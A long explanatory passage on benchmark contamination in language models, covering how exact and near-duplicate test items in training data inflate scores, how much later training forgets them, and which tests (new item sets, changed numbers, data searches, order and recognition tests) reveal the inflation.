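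The stage of training may matter just as much. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models from scratch with the copies in the pretraining data, while the other experiments finetuned models that could already handle varied wording. The proportion of copies in the data does not seem to explain the difference in results. With 316 copies, the MATH test set made up about two thirds of the training data for the smallest model and only about 6% for the largest, but neither model could handle rewording.

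Schaeffer and colleagues also used identical copies, which gave the models no reason to learn which features of a problem could change. Varied copies seem to help a model more broadly, as on MBPP. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they trained the larger CodeLlama model on HumanEval items translated into five programming languages, none of them Python. The model scored 67.1%, compared with 48.2% after training on C alone, but it also saw five versions of each item instead of one. Exact copies do not always produce such brittle memory, however. In the first MuSR experiment, training on them raised accuracy on the unseen half by 21 points.

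The models' small size and training from scratch seem to matter more than the use of identical copies. The experiments can't separate the first two factors, because the small models were also the ones trained from scratch. Separating them would take a larger model with exact copies of a test in its pretraining data and a reworded version of the same test.

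## Does the distortion grow with repeated copies as it does in PCR?

If repetition in training worked like PCR cycles, each extra copy of a test item would multiply r, the chance that something the model retained lets it correctly answer an item it would otherwise fail. Nearly all the experiments that vary the number of copies use exact duplicates, although near-duplicates are more like pseudogenes.

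### A jump near 100 copies

Schaeffer and colleagues trained models on data containing from 1 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, raising the number roughly threefold at each step. They used five model sizes, from 34 million to 344 million weights, and compared the results with a clean model of each size. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the total amount of training text stayed the same. Scores stayed near the clean models' with up to about 10 copies and jumped to the maximum at around 100.

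A hundred copies of the test set make up a large share of the training data for models this small. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per weight. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of its data. The smallest trained on only 680 million, so they made up about 21%. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta's Llama 3 was, would need more than 200,000 copies to reach 2%.

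A curve that starts flat, rises steeply and then levels off looks a lot like the fluorescence curve of a PCR reaction, where exponential growth goes undetected during the flat part. Exponential growth could in principle go undetected in a benchmark score too, and finding out requires a more sensitive measure than the score.

### What happens beneath the flat part

That measure is the loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to each correct next token. Schaeffer and colleagues computed it on MATH's reference solutions and fitted a formula for each number of copies R:

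L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

L is the loss, and C is the amount of pretraining computation, roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The second term shrinks as C grows; C₀(R) sets its size and α(R) sets how fast it shrinks. E(R) is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation.

E, the fitted limit on the loss, was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. These losses correspond to a geometric mean probability per correct token of about 2.7% with no copies and 97% with 316. The fitted limit with 316 copies is therefore close to perfect recall of the solutions.

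Even a single copy brought almost every model's loss below 3.594, the estimated limit for clean training. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one leaked copy can lower the loss more than infinite computation on clean data, provided the formula behind that estimate holds at any scale. The limit is a long extrapolation, because the computation used for their largest and smallest models differed only about a hundredfold. It is more useful to know that one copy already made a clear difference to the loss, because the first copy would matter least if the effect multiplied with each one.

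Gradual learning is enough to explain the jump in the score, because the models had to write out whole solutions. Suppose a solution is 100 tokens long and a single wrong token makes it incorrect. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will almost never produce a correct solution. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time.

### Diminishing returns on multiple-choice tests

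Multiple-choice tests avoid most of this problem, because the model only has to assign the correct option a higher probability than a few others. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used a mix of seven such benchmarks. They divided the questions into groups, inserted each group into the pretraining data a different number of times, and left out 10,000 questions. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight.

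| Weights | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

For the 350-million-weight model, the average gain per copy was 2.7 points for the first 4 copies, 1.8 for the next 8, about 1 for the next 20, and less than 0.1 for the last 112. The smallest model gained between 1.1 and 1.5 points per copy up to 32 copies, so its gain per copy took longer to shrink, but it never grew in the way that exponential copying requires.

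Converted into r, the accuracies show that 4, 12, 32 and 144 copies fixed 20%, 46%, 80% and 92% of the failures in the 350-million-weight model. Between 4 and 12 copies, r grew by about 11% per copy, compounded. At that rate it would have reached 100% by about 20 copies, but it was only 80% at 32. The results fit better if each copy fixes about 5% of the remaining failures. Fitted only to the 4-copy result, this rule predicts 48% at 12 copies and 83% at 32, close to the measured values. It overshoots at 144 copies, where it predicts nearly 100%.

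*Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, assumes that its signal follows a curve of the same shape, γ(1 − e^(−βm)), where m is the number of copies, γ is the ceiling and β is the sensitivity to each copy.

The ceiling also hides real differences between models. The largest model scored about 10 points higher than the smallest without contamination, but a point lower with 144 copies.

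### Fresh data and forgetting

Adding more cDNA to a PCR tube reduces a pseudogene's share of the reading. Fresh training data can similarly reduce the advantage a model gains from copies of benchmark questions. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on 40 tokens per weight, 12 copies gave it an advantage of 18 points. At 300 tokens per weight, they could no longer detect any advantage.

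A later experiment shows the same weakening in a larger model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, or about 140 tokens per weight. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. In the earlier 1.6-billion-weight model, which was trained on much less text, the gains were 16 and 43 points.

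Dilution alone doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. The 144 copies in 210 billion tokens make up the same share of the training data as about 22 copies would in the earlier model's 32 billion. That model gained 30 points from 12 copies and 40 from 32, so 22 copies should give a gain of well over 19 points. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that the newer model also forgot some of what it had learned.

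Bordt and colleagues tested forgetting by inserting all the copies during one early stretch of training. After another 20 tokens of clean text per weight, the copies still raised accuracy, whatever their number. After 100 tokens per weight, even 144 copies made no measurable difference. The clean text had to be new, because when they cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead, forgetting stalled before it was complete.

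They repeated the test with OLMo-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, by training a partly trained version further on data that included four copies of four benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. On two benchmarks the model no longer differed significantly from the clean version, and on the other two it kept about 2 points of the gain.

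Part of this forgetting comes from weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. If each step shrinks them by 0.003%, only about 5% of an update's direct contribution is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting was faster than this decay in all four settings they tried, and it happened even without weight decay. They estimate from the training settings of the largest Llama 3 model, without testing the model itself, that it had probably forgotten the first tenth of its data.

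The effect also depends on when the copies appear in training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and inserted test items and other texts at different stages. Models given the texts only in the first quarter of training did not retain them, while models given them only in the last quarter retained more than models given them throughout. Bordt and colleagues found instead that evenly spaced copies had a stronger effect than copies clustered early or late. They compared questions whose copies fell early or late by chance, so their clusters were less extreme, which may explain the disagreement.

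Contamination late in training is more worrying because little fresh data follows it. The paraphrased GPQA questions in Soofi S and the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3 both entered at late stages. Even a few copies can raise scores at that point. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights averaged 53.3% after finetuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after finetuning on 15,000 clean examples. Several of the benchmarks were mathematics competitions that require written solutions, as MATH does, so the threshold of 100 copies doesn't carry over to a capable model in finetuning. However, the experiment didn't test unseen items from the same benchmarks, so some of the 10.8-point difference may reflect real learning.

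Later training can also remove a memorised answer while improving the skill. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the finetuning made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting MATH's test solutions. In 14 of the 17 cases they tested, it also made the models better at predicting solutions to versions of the problems with changed numbers. The models were getting better at mathematics, but models of this size didn't improve enough to make up for what they forgot.

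### Long solutions and random sampling

A contaminated model's score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how the model chooses each token. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one, at 1 it draws at random according to the probabilities, and higher values make unlikely tokens more common.

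In the MATH experiments, scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the already tiny scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer and cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

Accuracy fell most on long solutions because they offer more chances to go wrong. With 316 copies, the same change in temperature cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and almost to zero at 400 tokens.

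Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by how the loss changes along a solution. For most of their models, the loss at token t was close to c + a·t^(−b), where c is a constant part and the rest fades as the solution goes on. (The letters here differ from theirs, to avoid confusion with the earlier formula.) Adding up the losses gives the approximate probability of reproducing all T tokens of a solution:

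P(T) ≈ exp[−c(T − 1) − (a/(1 − b))(T^(1−b) − 1)]

If c is clearly above 0, the probability falls exponentially with length. With c = 0.05 and a = 0, it is below 1% for a 100-token solution. If c is close to 0, the result depends on b. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, the probability is 41% at 100 tokens and 15% at 400. With b = 1.5, it is 91% at both lengths, because the risk of an error at each token falls so quickly that later tokens add little to the total. More copies move a model towards this last case, while a higher temperature moves it away.

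The effects of length and temperature were measured only with exact copies of one benchmark, in models with at most 344 million weights. A larger model that stops reproducing a memorised solution partway through might be able to work out the rest.

### Do near-duplicates add up?

Copies with small changes reinforce one another. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, finetuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on books into which they had inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens. They measured how well the model's loss distinguished these passages from similar ones it had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One copy of a passage gave 0.59 and ten exact copies gave 0.90. Replacing 4 tokens in each repeat lowered the score only to 0.87. Replacing 32 tokens lowered it to 0.68, which is still higher than the score for a single copy.

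This is evidence about memory for particular wording, and the *Hubble* experiments gave a very different result with paraphrased test questions. Wei, Godbole and colleagues put up to 256 different paraphrases of each MMLU question into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and both models scored no better than guessing on the original questions. The larger model had more than 20 times as many weights as any model in the MATH experiments, so small size can't be the only reason pretrained models fail to connect reworded questions.

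The model's lack of skill might be the reason. Without any contamination, the 8-billion-weight model scored only 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A version trained on five times as much text scored 53.9%, but the researchers did not run the paraphrase experiment at that scale. The models did learn from paraphrased biographies of invented people. After training on many rewordings, the 8-billion-weight model recalled personal details from a name alone more accurately than one trained on exact copies.

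In finetuning, near-duplicates raise scores, but more repetition does not always raise them further. When Spiesberger and colleagues mixed semantic duplicates of MuSR items into ordinary finetuning data, they tested the models halfway through, after 20 of the 40 exposures to each seen item. Qwen3.5 9B was already 15.0 points ahead of the clean model on seen items and 12.6 points ahead on unseen ones, about the same as its final leads of 15.3 and 11.4 points. But Olmo 3's lead on unseen items appeared only in the second half of training. Two measurements per model are too few to establish the shape of a curve, but for Qwen3.5 the effect had apparently levelled off by 20 exposures.

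## When is a gain from similar training items real skill?

A near-duplicate can teach a model something, whereas a pseudogene only adds error to a measurement. In the MuSR experiments, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points even on mysteries with no version in the training data, so the models must have learned something they could reuse. Whether that counts as real skill depends on how widely it applies.

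### Four things a model might learn

If a model's score rises after it trains on near-duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, the model may only be recalling answers. The small models that memorised MATH did this, and they failed when the numbers in the problems changed.

A model that improves after training on similar items may have learned a method that works only on that benchmark. The program that plans MuSR's mysteries gives the murderer a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect lacks one of the three and has some irrelevant suspicious fact instead. A model could learn to check for all three and ignore everything else. This rule would solve new mysteries from the same program, but it could easily fail on a detective story by a human writer.

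Other methods carry over to related tests. A model that learned from the Dolmino function how to process nested lists could use the technique on many programming tasks across benchmarks. Finally, the training may have made the model better at programming or reasoning in general, including on tasks that look nothing like the training items.

The table shows where scores should rise in each case.

| What the model learned | Seen items | Unseen items | Related benchmarks | A wide range of tests |
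|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | Yes | No | No | No |
| A method for one benchmark | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A method for related tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A broad skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model can learn several of these things at once, so the size of each gain matters as well as its presence. A "No" is informative only if the test could have shown a gain. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents improve with experience, notes that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, an improvement may be mere reuse of a template, and if they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn. The benchmark therefore puts five training tasks and five test tasks in the same business environment. It spreads the environment's rules over the training tasks and combines them in new ways in the test tasks.

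Broad skill is the hardest of the four to establish. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which adapts animal cognition experiments for artificial agents, points out that psychologists interpret an animal's success in light of its previous training and its familiarity with the apparatus. They also try to rule out other ways the animal could have solved the task. A battery of different tests is a partial solution, because a shortcut that works on one is unlikely to work on all of them.

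### What happened on the control benchmarks

Spiesberger and colleagues used a control for each benchmark in their finetuning experiments: True Detective (difficult detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Training items | Control benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | True Detective | 28.3% | 27.7% |
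| MuSR, three kinds of semantic duplicate | True Detective | 28.3% | 28.3% to 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | ARC-Challenge | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, four kinds of semantic duplicate | ARC-Challenge | 50.1% | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | HumanEval | 55.3% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | HumanEval | 55.3% | 67.0% |

The MuSR results fit what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization, where scores improve on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. But they describe the flat control scores as only weak evidence, with good reason.

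True Detective is so hard that Olmo 3 scores close to chance on it. A model that can barely follow the puzzles might not benefit from a better way of comparing suspects, even if the method would help on easier stories. With a standard error of about 3.3 points, a small real gain could also go unnoticed. When the researchers mixed semantic duplicates of MuSR into ordinary finetuning data, Qwen3 8B improved modestly on True Detective, while Olmo 3 again stayed flat. Perhaps some of what the models learned from MuSR carries over, but Olmo 3 was too weak on the control for it to show.

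ARC-Challenge's science questions have little in common with ZebraLogic's puzzles about who lives in which house, so even a large improvement in logical deduction might leave the ARC-Challenge score unchanged. Most of the ZebraLogic runs also had no gain to transfer, since only exact duplicates had clearly raised accuracy on the unseen puzzles.

The evidence against a broad skill is somewhat stronger. After a shorter finetuning run on MuSR duplicates, the model's scores on six tests of school science, reading comprehension and common sense changed by less than 1.5 points. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that future studies report a control that comes from the same domain as the target benchmark and on which the model already scores well above chance.

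HumanEval meets both conditions, and it is the control whose score rose. The gain of 11.7 points is about 19 more correct programs out of 164. This gain alone could be luck, because it is only about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, and one result of that size among 14 control scores would not be very surprising. But the model trained on semantic duplicates also scored 17.8 points higher than the one trained on exact duplicates, and chance is much less likely to explain that difference.

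Training on semantic duplicates also fixed a larger share of the model's earlier failures on HumanEval (about 26%) than on the unseen half of MBPP (about 13%). If the model had learned only a method for MBPP, one would expect the larger improvement on MBPP.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, another version of their paper, suggest that the set of semantic duplicates was varied enough to require some generalization. Claude Opus 4.5 had written five paraphrases of each task and five working programs. Each program had to differ in structure from the earlier ones and have an explanatory comment above every line. A student could learn much more from such material than from repetitions of a single solution.

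The gain may reflect overlap between MBPP and HumanEval rather than real skill. Both consist largely of short, everyday exercises, so a near-duplicate of an MBPP item could also be a near-duplicate of a HumanEval item. To help settle this, researchers could compare the gain on HumanEval problems that have a counterpart in MBPP with the gain on those that don't.

### Does the definition condemn ordinary learning?

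One MBPP task is to sort a dictionary by value. Spiesberger and colleagues found a few lines of Python that do this in Olmo 3's training data, under a Chinese comment asking for it. Another task is to remove the odd numbers from a list, and its match in the training data asks for a function that keeps the even ones. Exercises like these appear in almost any introduction to programming. If they count as contamination, a developer could produce a clean model only by removing much of the material people use to learn programming.

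The kinds of match the search found strengthen the objection. In 42.9% of the classified MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but needed the same algorithm. In another 22.6%, the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. "Contamination" seems too strong a word for pairs like these, since learning an algorithm from one problem and applying it to another is what teachers hope students will do.

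Spiesberger and colleagues think much of the overlap is accidental and don't accuse developers of cheating. They also warn readers not to conclude that the gains are illusory. They argue that if the training data covers every MBPP task, a high score may show only that the model handles familiar tasks well. The score is then weak evidence of out-of-distribution generalization, which is success on problems unlike those in training.

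This reply answers the objection about ordinary exercises fairly well, because a model can learn something legitimately without showing that it can handle unfamiliar tasks. The paper also considers the more basic objection that out-of-distribution generalization may no longer be the only goal, and that developers might do better to include all common tasks in training. A model built this way could be very useful even if its generalization were largely shallow.

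They accept this as a valid aim, with two reservations. Developers who pursue it should say openly that their benchmark scores no longer depend on the usual separation of training and test data. Even a model that perfectly combines what it has seen may not be equivalent, in practice, to one that can handle new kinds of problems. The difference should matter most for unusual requests, which common tasks represent least well.

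Leech, a co-author of *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, observes in the paper that benchmark scores could be rising because models generalize better, or because growing training sets leave fewer tasks unfamiliar. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. Even new tests may contain familiar questions. Leech reports that at least 3 of the 15 questions in a 2025 AIME exam had close variants online when the students sat it.

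### The same practice for every model

A developer can also prepare a model for a type of test without using near-duplicates of its items, for example by adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data or choosing the data based on its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard it as malpractice, because models trained to predict web text have to learn to answer questions somehow. But it makes comparisons unfair, because some models have had more practice than others.

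To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this formula to the scores (some letters differ from theirs):

A = k + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

A is accuracy, k is the accuracy expected from guessing, and C is the amount of pretraining computation. Accuracy stays at the guessing level until log C reaches c, then rises at a rate set by α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal computation, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

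To correct for this, they gave every model the same practice before testing it. For MMLU, they finetuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K on about 600,000 mathematics exercises. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

A further check used only older models and gave some copies the practice first. These copies led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. After both groups received the full practice, the lead was 0.6 points. Practice alone can therefore produce a gap of about this size, and giving both groups the full practice can remove it. For GSM8K, though, practice is hard to separate from learning, since some of the older models may have caught up because 600,000 exercises taught them mathematics.

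The evidence from multiple-choice tests is easier to interpret. Newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice questions without knowing more. MMLU normally asks the model to pick from a list of answers, but evaluators can leave out the list and compare the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, the newer models' lead on MMLU was less than 1 point. They had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, either, until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both in MMLU's format, which gave the newer models leads of 12.0 and 11.4 points.

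A control benchmark is more convincing when it tests the same skill in a different format. Skill with multiple-choice questions carries over between benchmarks, so the score on a multiple-choice control would rise even if the model had learned no new facts. HumanEval and MBPP both involve writing short Python functions that are checked with test cases, so part of the HumanEval gain could also come from familiarity with the format.

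Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal for athletes. The remedy for benchmarks follows the same logic, but it requires finetuning each model, which outsiders often can't do with leading commercial ones. It also isn't designed to remove memorised answers, so a model that had trained on the test items themselves might keep some of its advantage.

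Hardt has since written a book on benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults.

### What the score is supposed to show

The formula for the inflated score includes g, the chance that training rescues an item that has no near-duplicate. The size of the inflation depends on whether g counts as skill. In the earlier example, s was 0.60, d was 0.5 and r was 0.4. If g is 0.2 instead of 0, the score is 0.72. The model would score 0.68 on new items of the same type with no near-duplicates in the training data. It would score 0.60 on an equally difficult test of the same skill to which none of the gain from training carried over. The score of 0.72 is therefore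 4 points too high as a prediction for new items of that type and 12 points too high as a measure of the wider skill.

For some purposes, a score raised by near-duplicates in the training data isn't too high. A company might use a model's MBPP score to judge whether it can write routine Python functions. If the company's programmers mostly need to sort dictionaries and flatten lists, near-duplicates of those tasks in the training data are an advantage, since even a recalled program is useful if it is correct.

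A claim about new items of the same type is harder to support. After finetuning on MuSR duplicates, Olmo 3 solved about 87% of the unseen mysteries. This is a reasonable estimate of its accuracy on new mysteries from the same program, because it had no version of the unseen ones to recall. Its score on the seen mysteries could not support that claim without a comparison to its score on unseen ones.

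The same 87% would be poor evidence that Olmo 3 had become much better at reasoning. Showing that would require gains on other reasoning tests, and the model's score on True Detective stayed near 28%. True Detective is a weak control, so the flat score leaves the claim unproven but does not refute it.

Claims that one model or training method is better than another also require that the models were similarly prepared for the test. Soofi S's lead on GPQA-Diamond looked like evidence for its German training recipe until outsiders found paraphrases of the test questions in its data. Even if those paraphrases taught the model some real science, the lead could not show that the recipe was better, because the rival model might have gained as much from them.

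## Which tests of a trained model reveal the inflation?

Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, but they can test the finished model. The available tests resemble the two kinds of laboratory control for pseudogenes. Some use items that the model should not have seen, just as a well-placed primer avoids amplifying the pseudogene. Others look for signs that the model has memorized the benchmark's text, just as a reaction without reverse transcriptase detects only DNA that was already in the sample.

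Tests of memory match their laboratory counterpart, the reaction without reverse transcriptase, less closely. That reaction shows how much leftover DNA adds to the reading, but a test of memory usually gives a probability or percentage that can't be converted into points of accuracy. Tasks with arbitrary answers, as in *LeakScale*, avoid this problem, but someone has to add them to the training data first.

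| Test | Laboratory counterpart | Can it detect near-duplicates? |
|---|---|---|
| New items of the same kind | Assay that leaves the decoy out | Yes, unless they help equally with the new items |
| Old items with new numbers or requirements | Assay that leaves the decoy out | Some, unless the model learned the general method |
| Items with no match in the training data | Assay that leaves the decoy out | Only those that the data search finds |
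| Probability of the test's text | Control with only the decoy | Unreliable even for exact copies |
| Order of the items | Control with only the decoy | No, only exact copies in the published order |
| Recognising or reciting the text | Control with only the decoy | No, only exact copies |
| Effect of an added example on predictions | Control with only the decoy | Yes, but it also responds to other similar data |

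### New items of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems meant to match GSM8K. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. The team also dropped problems until the answers in the two sets were similar in size.

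The new problems matched GSM8K well. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication each did about equally well on both sets.

The most affected models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised part of it. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues think these models were probably good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Because of the factor (1 − s) in the score formula, near-duplicates can add at most 5 points to the score of a model that can solve 95% of the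 items by skill, so the lack of a drop does not show that the training data was clean.

A drop can have other causes. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones. Without the checks on people and older models, a drop on GSM1k could have the same explanation. With about 1,200 items in each set and an accuracy of 80%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of 2 points in a single model could easily be due to chance.

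Testing a model on new items of the same type reveals only gains that are specific to the old items. In the MuSR experiments, finetuning raised accuracy by about 20 points on both seen and unseen mysteries, so a new set from the same program would probably have shown no drop. Detecting a gain that extends to new items requires a control benchmark.

A private test also doesn't stay new forever. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k unpublished at first but committed to releasing it by June 2025. They also had to send the problems to commercial providers to test the providers' models.

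### New numbers in old problems

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is expensive, and competition problems are even harder to write. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the work by having a language model convert each existing problem into a template with blanks, a program that fills in the blanks, and a program that computes the answer. Once the answer program reproduces the known answer from the original values, the template can produce any number of new versions with different names, numbers and wording. Converting all 1,319 GSM8K test problems cost about $100.

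The average accuracy of 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 84.46% on the original AIME 2024 problems to 70.25% on new versions of them, and every model did worse. The drop was about half as large on AIME 2025, which had been public for less time. Accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K or on Beyond-AIME, a set of problems at least as hard as AIME's but less widely used.

The two flat results serve as controls. If changing the numbers made problems harder in general, scores on Beyond-AIME should have fallen too. GSM8K is widely known but easy, so models gain little from remembering it. Familiarity with particular problems is therefore the best explanation for the drop on AIME 2024, although the size of the effect is uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the drop equals about four of them. All 16 models got the same new versions, so a few harder ones would have lowered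 every score. AIME's original numbers are also easy to work with by hand, and the new ones may not be.

An unchanged score is harder to interpret. A model that learned a method from a near-duplicate can apply it to new numbers, and the test won't detect that help. Rewriting GSM8K may also have repaired some faulty questions, since the share that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong fell from 2.12% to 0.76%. Those repairs could hide a small drop in score caused by unfamiliar questions.

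MaxxBench, published in October 2026, applies the same idea to programming agents. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, and updates the test cases to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. However, changing a requirement may also make a task harder. A comparison with equally modified tasks from a little-known benchmark, like the one with Beyond-AIME, would help to separate the effect of contamination from that of added difficulty.

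### Items with and without a match

Anyone who can search the training data can compare the model's scores on benchmark items with and without a match there. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, but the method is popular with developers because it requires no extra training or new items.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, examined inflation on 13 benchmarks in seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. They define the estimated performance gain as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items not flagged as contaminated. For the largest Llama model, the gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For the largest Pythia models, it was roughly 2 to 8 points, depending on the benchmark.

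The result depends on how the search defines a match. Flagging items by their longest match showed a significant gain in 54 combinations of model and benchmark, while the other three methods each showed one in between 33 and 37. Only the longest-match method showed any gain on GSM8K, MBPP or MATH. Searches that required matches longer than eight tokens, or more than one occurrence in the training data, missed contamination that affected scores. But for each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the cut-off that made the gain most statistically significant, which could exaggerate it.

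The comparison can also hide most of the inflation, as the score formula shows. Suppose that s = 0.60, d = 0.5, r = 0.4 and g = 0.3, so half the items have a near-duplicate. Training rescues 40% of the model's failures on those items and 30% of its failures on the others. The scores are then:

- Items with a near-duplicate: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.76
- Items without one: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.72
- The whole benchmark: 0.74

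The gap between the two halves is 4 points and the estimated performance gain is only 2, yet the score is 14 points above the 0.60 that the model would get through skill alone. The unflagged items can't serve as a clean baseline because training on the flagged half's near-duplicates also helped the model answer them. Their score of 0.72 fairly predicts performance only on new items of the same type. Olmo 3's MuSR results were an extreme case, because accuracy rose about equally on the seen and unseen halves.

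Near-duplicates that the search misses cause a similar problem, even when g is 0. With the other values unchanged, the score is 0.68, which is 8 points too high. If the search finds matches for only 5 of the 50 items that have near-duplicates, the other 45 remain among the 95 "clean" items. Those 95 items score about 0.676, so the estimated performance gain would be 0.4 points. This could realistically happen, because word matching misses most semantic duplicates.

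The comparison can instead overstate the inflation if the flagged items are easier. A model that solved 70% of the flagged items and 50% of the others by skill would show a 20-point gap with no contamination effect. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) cites an audit of question-answering benchmarks in which models did much worse on questions when neither the answer nor a close paraphrase of the question was in the training data. Some of that difference could arise because unusual questions are harder.

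### Probability and order

Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to the text's tokens. The simplest test of memorization therefore checks whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to a benchmark's text. But predictable text also has a high probability. Some versions of the test try to correct for this by looking only at the least probable tokens, or by comparing the probability with how much a file-compression program can shrink the text.

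These tests often perform well when the seen texts are older than the unseen ones. *Excess Separability* explains that this is misleading because texts from different years differ in topic and style, so a classifier that doesn't use the model at all can often tell them apart. In an experiment with Pythia models that compared training and held-out text from the same collection, the tests did little better than chance. The activation probe that *Excess Separability* proposes produced one apparently significant result, which was no longer significant after a correction for extra variation. The probe also detected no contamination in models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose.

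The order of the questions provides a much cleaner test. A model that never saw the benchmark file is no more likely to assign a high probability to the published order than to any other. The tester compares the probability the model assigns to the published order with the probabilities it assigns to many shuffled ones. If the published order is more probable than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has almost certainly seen the file. This is one of the few tests with a valid measure of statistical significance. However, it can't detect paraphrases, a file with the questions in another order, or questions that entered the training data one at a time.

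### Recognising and reciting the text

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognizes benchmark items. Each question offers an original item, three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and a "none of these" option, and the model has to pick the original. The model only needs to return a letter, so the method works even when its output probabilities are unavailable.

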